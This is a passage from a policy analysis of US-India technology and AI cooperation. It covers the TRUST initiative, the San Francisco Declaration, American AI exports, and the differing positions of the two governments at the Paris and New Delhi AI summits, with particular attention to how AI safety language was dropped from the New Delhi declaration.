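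The coalition went further on 15 November 2026, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, India, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials, components and know-how, from theft or acquisition by hostile actors. They also agreed to protect infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications, from disruption or takeover.

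India accepted a common approach to identifying these assets and committed to help safeguard them, but it got no guaranteed supplies in return. The declaration gives India no automatic access to controlled technology and no manufacturing contract, according to *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), from the small Indian site Makhana Mornings.

This kind of security protects AI systems from outsiders but doesn't address model safety, which concerns what the systems themselves do. A model running on chips from an approved factory, in a guarded data centre, with its weights protected from theft, could still give a user dangerous instructions or work around its developer's limits, and inspecting the supply chain would not reveal either problem.

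The two subjects do overlap. Preventing theft helps safety too, because a developer's safeguards no longer protect anyone once someone steals a dangerous model's weights. The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). That group could take up model testing if its members wanted, and it would be the natural place to start because the other four deal with pro-innovation policy, adoption, supply chain cooperation and security hubs.

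### Researchers and cables

TRUST has also produced a research programme, the TRUST Fellowship. The US mission announced on 7 September 2026 that Gor had launched it, according to Prokerala's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026). The fellowship pays American postdoctoral researchers and early-career academics to spend 12 months on joint projects with Indian institutions in AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. Its named supporters are the Indian business figures Kris Gopalakrishnan and Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw. Fellows could study how to test models for safety, but the announcement did not make this a priority.

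Undersea cables matter for the infrastructure side of TRUST because they carry data between Indian data centres and the rest of the world. In February 2025 the leaders welcomed Meta's plan for a cable of more than 50,000 kilometres linking five continents. India said it would invest in maintaining, repairing and financing cables in the Indian Ocean, using "trusted vendors", where "trusted" describes the supplier, as it does with chips. Gor reported in May 2026 that Google had broken ground on a cable landing terminal in April.

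### The American stack and Indian dependence

The Trump administration wants this infrastructure to use American technology at every layer. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can help with financing and diplomacy. The order requires each package to include measures to secure its models, but it does not require testing with the buyer's government.

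In September 2026, after a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in North Carolina, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States and India were trying "to build that AI stack together", according to IANS's *US sees India as 'extraordinary' AI partner, says Howard Lutnick* (2026). He added that "the frontier models are clearly American models", but that other countries could develop national champions in other parts of the stack and decide for themselves whether to deploy frontier or open-weight models. India's "sovereign" models would presumably fit somewhere below the American ones.

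Many in India worry about what happens to a country in that position. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India argues that access to frontier models is becoming "geopolitically charged" and India should think beyond the applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure. The diffusion rule, which Washington wrote and withdrew unilaterally, had already given India reason for concern.

The American reply is that a country gains sovereignty by using the best available technology for its own purposes. Williams reports in *US outlines AI sovereignty initiative at India AI Impact Summit* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described sovereignty at the New Delhi summit as control over infrastructure, data, models and policy, while the US delegation promoted American exports as the fastest route to deployment. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told an audience there that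 India should use American investment and build services for its citizens on top of it.

There is a good practical case for this. Richard Rossow, an American specialist on India, said in The Week's *Inward-looking trade approach likely to persist beyond Trump* (2026) that true sovereignty in hardware was "extremely challenging", since India makes no advanced AI chips and is unlikely to compete in frontier models. But he thought sovereignty was crucial for national security uses such as intelligence analysis. A country that tried to build everything itself would probably have worse AI for its hospitals and schools.

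Still, the American argument is mostly about quality, while India worries mostly about access. Even the best model is a poor foundation for public services if another government can restrict access to it. Open-weight models help because India could keep running a copy it had already downloaded, but it would still need foreign chips. SCSP and ORF America proposed a programme to sell India refurbished American GPUs that are three to five years old. That would make computing cheaper but leave India relying on hardware that American companies no longer find economical.

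Depending on American frontier models also gives India an interest in their safety. If its public services will run on these models, its AI Safety Institute has good reason to want to test them in Indian languages before deployment. Lutnick's offer, as reported, did not include a right to do so.

### Where safety cooperation stands

The 2025 joint statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership and the June 2026 statement do not provide for joint tests of AI models or a channel for reporting AI incidents, and they do not mention an agreement between CAISI and India's AI Safety Institute. Published accounts of the San Francisco Declaration mention none of these either. Staff at the two institutes may well be in contact, and governments do not announce every technical exchange. But if TRUST has led to any formal safety cooperation, neither government has made it a visible part of the programme.

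The two governments now partly agree on regulation. At the North Carolina meeting, all G20 members, including India, agreed on the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology. These recommend applying existing sector rules where appropriate and reserving new regulation for novel issues, which is close to what MeitY's committee had proposed in 2025. But agreeing on when to regulate doesn't require anyone to share test results.

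The United States has been more willing to discuss AI incidents with China, its main rival, than with India. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announcement is not yet a working channel, but it is a specific promise of safety cooperation, and TRUST's published terms contain nothing like it.

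Rivals have a particular need for such a channel because either might mistake an accident with an AI system for an attack, whereas friendly governments can call each other directly. China also develops frontier models of its own. The channel therefore doesn't mean that Washington trusts China more, but it does show that the administration's dislike of "fear" has not stopped it from negotiating about AI risks where it saw a reason to. India's reason would be different, because it is a very large user of American models, and a serious failure in one of them could harm many Indians before anyone in Washington noticed.

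In February 2026, SCSP and ORF America had suggested a way to fill the gap. Drawing on meetings with more than 120 experts, they proposed a standing AI Standards Council between the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISI sits, and the Bureau of Indian Standards. Each year the council would choose areas where the two countries most needed common standards, such as testing and certifying the safety and cybersecurity of AI systems. It would also look for ways for each country to recognise the other's compliance tests, so that companies could avoid repeating them. Separately, SCSP and ORF America proposed that the two countries' cybersecurity agencies share information about AI threats and adopt a common format for reporting incidents.

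Much of the council's appeal was that it would lower costs for companies, and the document proposing it also recommended a publicity campaign against "anti-AI narratives". Even so, the council would have revived iCET's pledge on common standards and, unlike iCET, assigned the work to named agencies. Contributors to the document included people from the US embassy in Delhi and from MeitY's summit secretariat, so both governments probably knew of the idea. They left it out of the AI Opportunity Partnership that same month, and there is no clear public record of either government taking it up since.

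## Where did the two governments stand at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

India helped run both summits and signed both final texts. The United States refused to sign in Paris in February 2025 but signed in New Delhi a year later, even though its officials had become more hostile to global rules in the meantime. Much of the reason is that the New Delhi Declaration contained very little of what had reportedly bothered US officials about the Paris text.

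The Paris and New Delhi summits belong to a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That first meeting had about 100 participants and focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. For the Paris summit, France invited more than 1,000 people and shifted the focus towards investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.

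### Modi and Vance in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron made Modi co-chair of the Paris summit and invited him to give the opening address on 11 February 2025 (Embassy of India, Paris, *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). India had also helped prepare the summit. For seven months, Abhishek Singh of MeitY and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry had chaired a working group on AI governance made up of 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group looked for points of consensus on issues ranging from technical standards to safety frameworks.

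Modi began with an example of bias. He said that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably show them using their right, because that is what dominates the training data. He then called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards", according to the PMIndia transcript. He used "governance" broadly, to include managing risks, promoting innovation and making sure that poorer countries had access to computing power, talent, data and money.

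Vice President JD Vance told the same audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and that restricting development would unfairly benefit established companies. He criticised the European Union's rules on online content and data protection, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

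Modi and Vance both called for innovation in their speeches. Vance praised Modi's point about jobs, adding that AI would make people more productive rather than replace them. He also wanted "international regulatory regimes," but ones that would help companies create AI instead of strangling it. The main difference was that Modi wanted governments to build something together, while Vance mostly wanted them to leave American companies alone.

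### Why the United States refused to sign

The Paris summit produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, study AI's effects on jobs and energy use, and coordinate international governance. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

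None of this was legally binding, and the word "regulation" does not appear in the text, so Vance's attack on heavy regulation doesn't fully explain why his government refused to sign. The more specific reasons come from second-hand accounts. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the consultancy DGA Group, mentions reported objections to the words "inclusive and sustainable" and to language about the UN. It adds that the US delegation had pushed for criticism of China. The final text contained none, and China signed it.

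Britain also refused, but for almost the opposite reason. Its government complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

### Why India chose "impact"

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026 and chose the word "impact" for its title. After Paris, the consultancy DGA Group had heard from senior figures that India meant to put "safety" back in the title, though DGA Group expected "security".

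Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) explain the choice in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. Earlier summits had mostly dealt with how to develop and govern frontier models safely, whereas India wanted to focus on what existing AI could do for people whom earlier technology had served badly. The Indian organisers put farming, health, education and public services at the centre. They also opened the summit to the public, which S. Krishnan of MeitY described as a deliberate effort to democratise it, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, while Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000.

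India also had commercial reasons. The government expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, and it used the summit to advertise Indian companies and the country's digital public infrastructure. Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The theme of impact suited India both as a developing country that wanted better access to AI and as a host that wanted investors.

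### The seven pillars

The New Delhi Declaration has seven short parts, each attached to at least one voluntary project. The text, as Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces it, covers:

- **Democratizing AI resources:** affordable access to the basic tools, with a charter on spreading them more widely.
- **Economic growth and social good:** a shared collection of AI projects that have worked, so that other countries can copy them.
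- **Secure and trusted AI:** a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices called the Trusted AI Commons.
- **Science:** a network of research institutions.
- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging lessons about adoption.
- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** principles for using less energy.

The second of these is a collection that includes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms, with details of the money, staff and technology it needs. Singh and colleagues report that African countries with similar legal traditions are now piloting the system, but warn that the collection will become unreliable unless someone pays to keep it up to date.

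The signatories committed to very little. They mostly "take note of" these projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without promising to support them. The signatories took note of the charter, for example, but only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

The New Delhi declaration covers safety in three sentences, all in the part on secure and trusted AI, and never uses the word. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Safety had been more prominent in the preparations, when the working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons". This appears to be what the declaration calls the Trusted AI Commons. It is not clear who wanted the new name.

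When India released the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Brookings used that figure in March. At the end of April, Singh and colleagues listed 92 countries and the same two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

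### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian firm Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. In the first commitment, they promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, which governments could use to study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity.

The other promise was to improve the testing of models in under-represented languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies and governments would develop datasets and benchmarks together, but each participant could choose its own tools and evaluation methods. This flexibility probably made the promise easier to sign, but it means two companies' results may not be comparable. *A Multilingual Paradigm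 for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless called the promise a clear, though nonbinding, requirement and the first of its kind.

The language promise could help with safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Telugu, and only someone testing in Telugu would notice. But the stated aim is to make models work well for more people, and a company could keep its promise by measuring only translation quality. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the commitments did not overtly mention the work on AI risks at earlier summits. The commitments also involve companies and the Indian government, so they are not safety cooperation between India and the United States.

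### Did Washington change its mind?

On 20 February 2026, Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and said AI governance "must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States signed the declaration the next day.

Brookings suggests that the signature might show some openness to voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. Kratsios's speech gives some support for this. He said that policy frameworks to protect the public interest were necessary for people to trust AI, and the declaration contains a similar line. He also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, which CAISI would help run, so the administration was not against technical standards.

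The trouble with this explanation is that the Paris statement was nonbinding too. If voluntary cooperation was acceptable in itself, the United States could have signed in 2025. The two texts differ much more in their subjects and vocabulary than in their legal force:

| | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | Cooperation on AI governance; commitment to two UN projects | No mention of governance or the UN; "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
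| **Regulation** | No mention | No mention |
| **Inclusion** | "Inclusive" in the title; human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity in the text | None of these terms; affordable access for all countries |
| **Environment** | "Sustainable" in the title; work on AI's environmental effects | Energy efficiency and demands on natural resources, but not "sustainable" |
| **Safety** | Praise for the work at Bletchley and Seoul | No mention of safety; three sentences on security and trust |
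| **Binding force** | None | None, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times |

The New Delhi text omits almost every word that the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. Kratsios's speech suggests that they still disliked such language, since he complained about "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". He also opposed international rules more strongly than Vance, who had at least allowed that an international regime could be good.

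The timing also suggests that his speech had little effect on the declaration's wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to member states on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. India's government delayed the release by a day, but said it did so to get more signatures. The United States may have influenced earlier drafts.

Britain's behaviour also suggests that the United States more likely signed because the New Delhi declaration required little than because Washington had changed its position. Britain had rejected the Paris statement because it contained too little on global governance, then signed the New Delhi declaration, which did not mention governance at all. The United States may also have wanted to please its host, though this is only a guess. On 20 February India had joined Pax Silica and the two governments had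 issued their AI Opportunity Partnership, so refusing to sign India's declaration the next day would have been awkward.

The New Delhi declaration was still a diplomatic success for India. Singh and colleagues credit it with balancing very different approaches to AI, and few AI documents have the support of the United States, China and Russia. India got that support by leaving out most of what those countries might have argued about.

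### Safety and access

Critics had complained since Paris that the summits were neglecting safety. DGA Group reports that the French organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a discussion of the first International AI Safety Report to a side event. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that report, warned that leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was too vague.

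The complaints after New Delhi were similar. In Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Mark Brakel of the same institute said that people had discussed loss of control, national security and child safety in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, saw the American signature as evidence of an agenda that suited the industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was more positive. He thought it mattered most that there were any commitments at all, and hoped that governments would build binding ones on them.

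India argues that a country without enough computing power, data or skilled workers has to address that shortage first. Modi had made this case in Paris, and at the start of the New Delhi summit Vaishnaw spoke of making AI "accessible to all". Vaishnaw also said that countries must find collective ways to reduce risk, with human safety and dignity "at the heart of AI".

Some people who work on AI's harms found the emphasis refreshing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that audits AI systems, told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used India's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked hearing people talk seriously about welfare. Kratsios made his own access argument, claiming that a focus on "speculative risks" shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

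India's answer supports adding access to the agenda but is a weak reason to remove safety. Farmers and patients who rely on an AI system need someone to have tested it, and poorer countries often have fewer people who can do so. The Paris signatories included both subjects in one text. India's guidelines list safety among their principles, so the New Delhi declaration probably reflects what many governments would sign more than what India believes.

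### The UN and BRICS

India and the United States disagree most clearly about the UN. India backed both the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel when it signed the Paris statement. The UN General Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members by the time of the New Delhi summit. In his speech there, Kratsios singled out the dialogue as one of the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

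India's support for the UN's work has limits, though. India had the best opportunity of any government to promote that work at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, with the first UN dialogue due that July, but its declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives".

India has backed a larger UN role in AI governance through BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia and that India chairs in 2026. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of global AI governance. Seven months later, India and the United States pledged to adopt pro-innovation rules. India can support both because neither text obliges it to give the UN any power over its AI policy.
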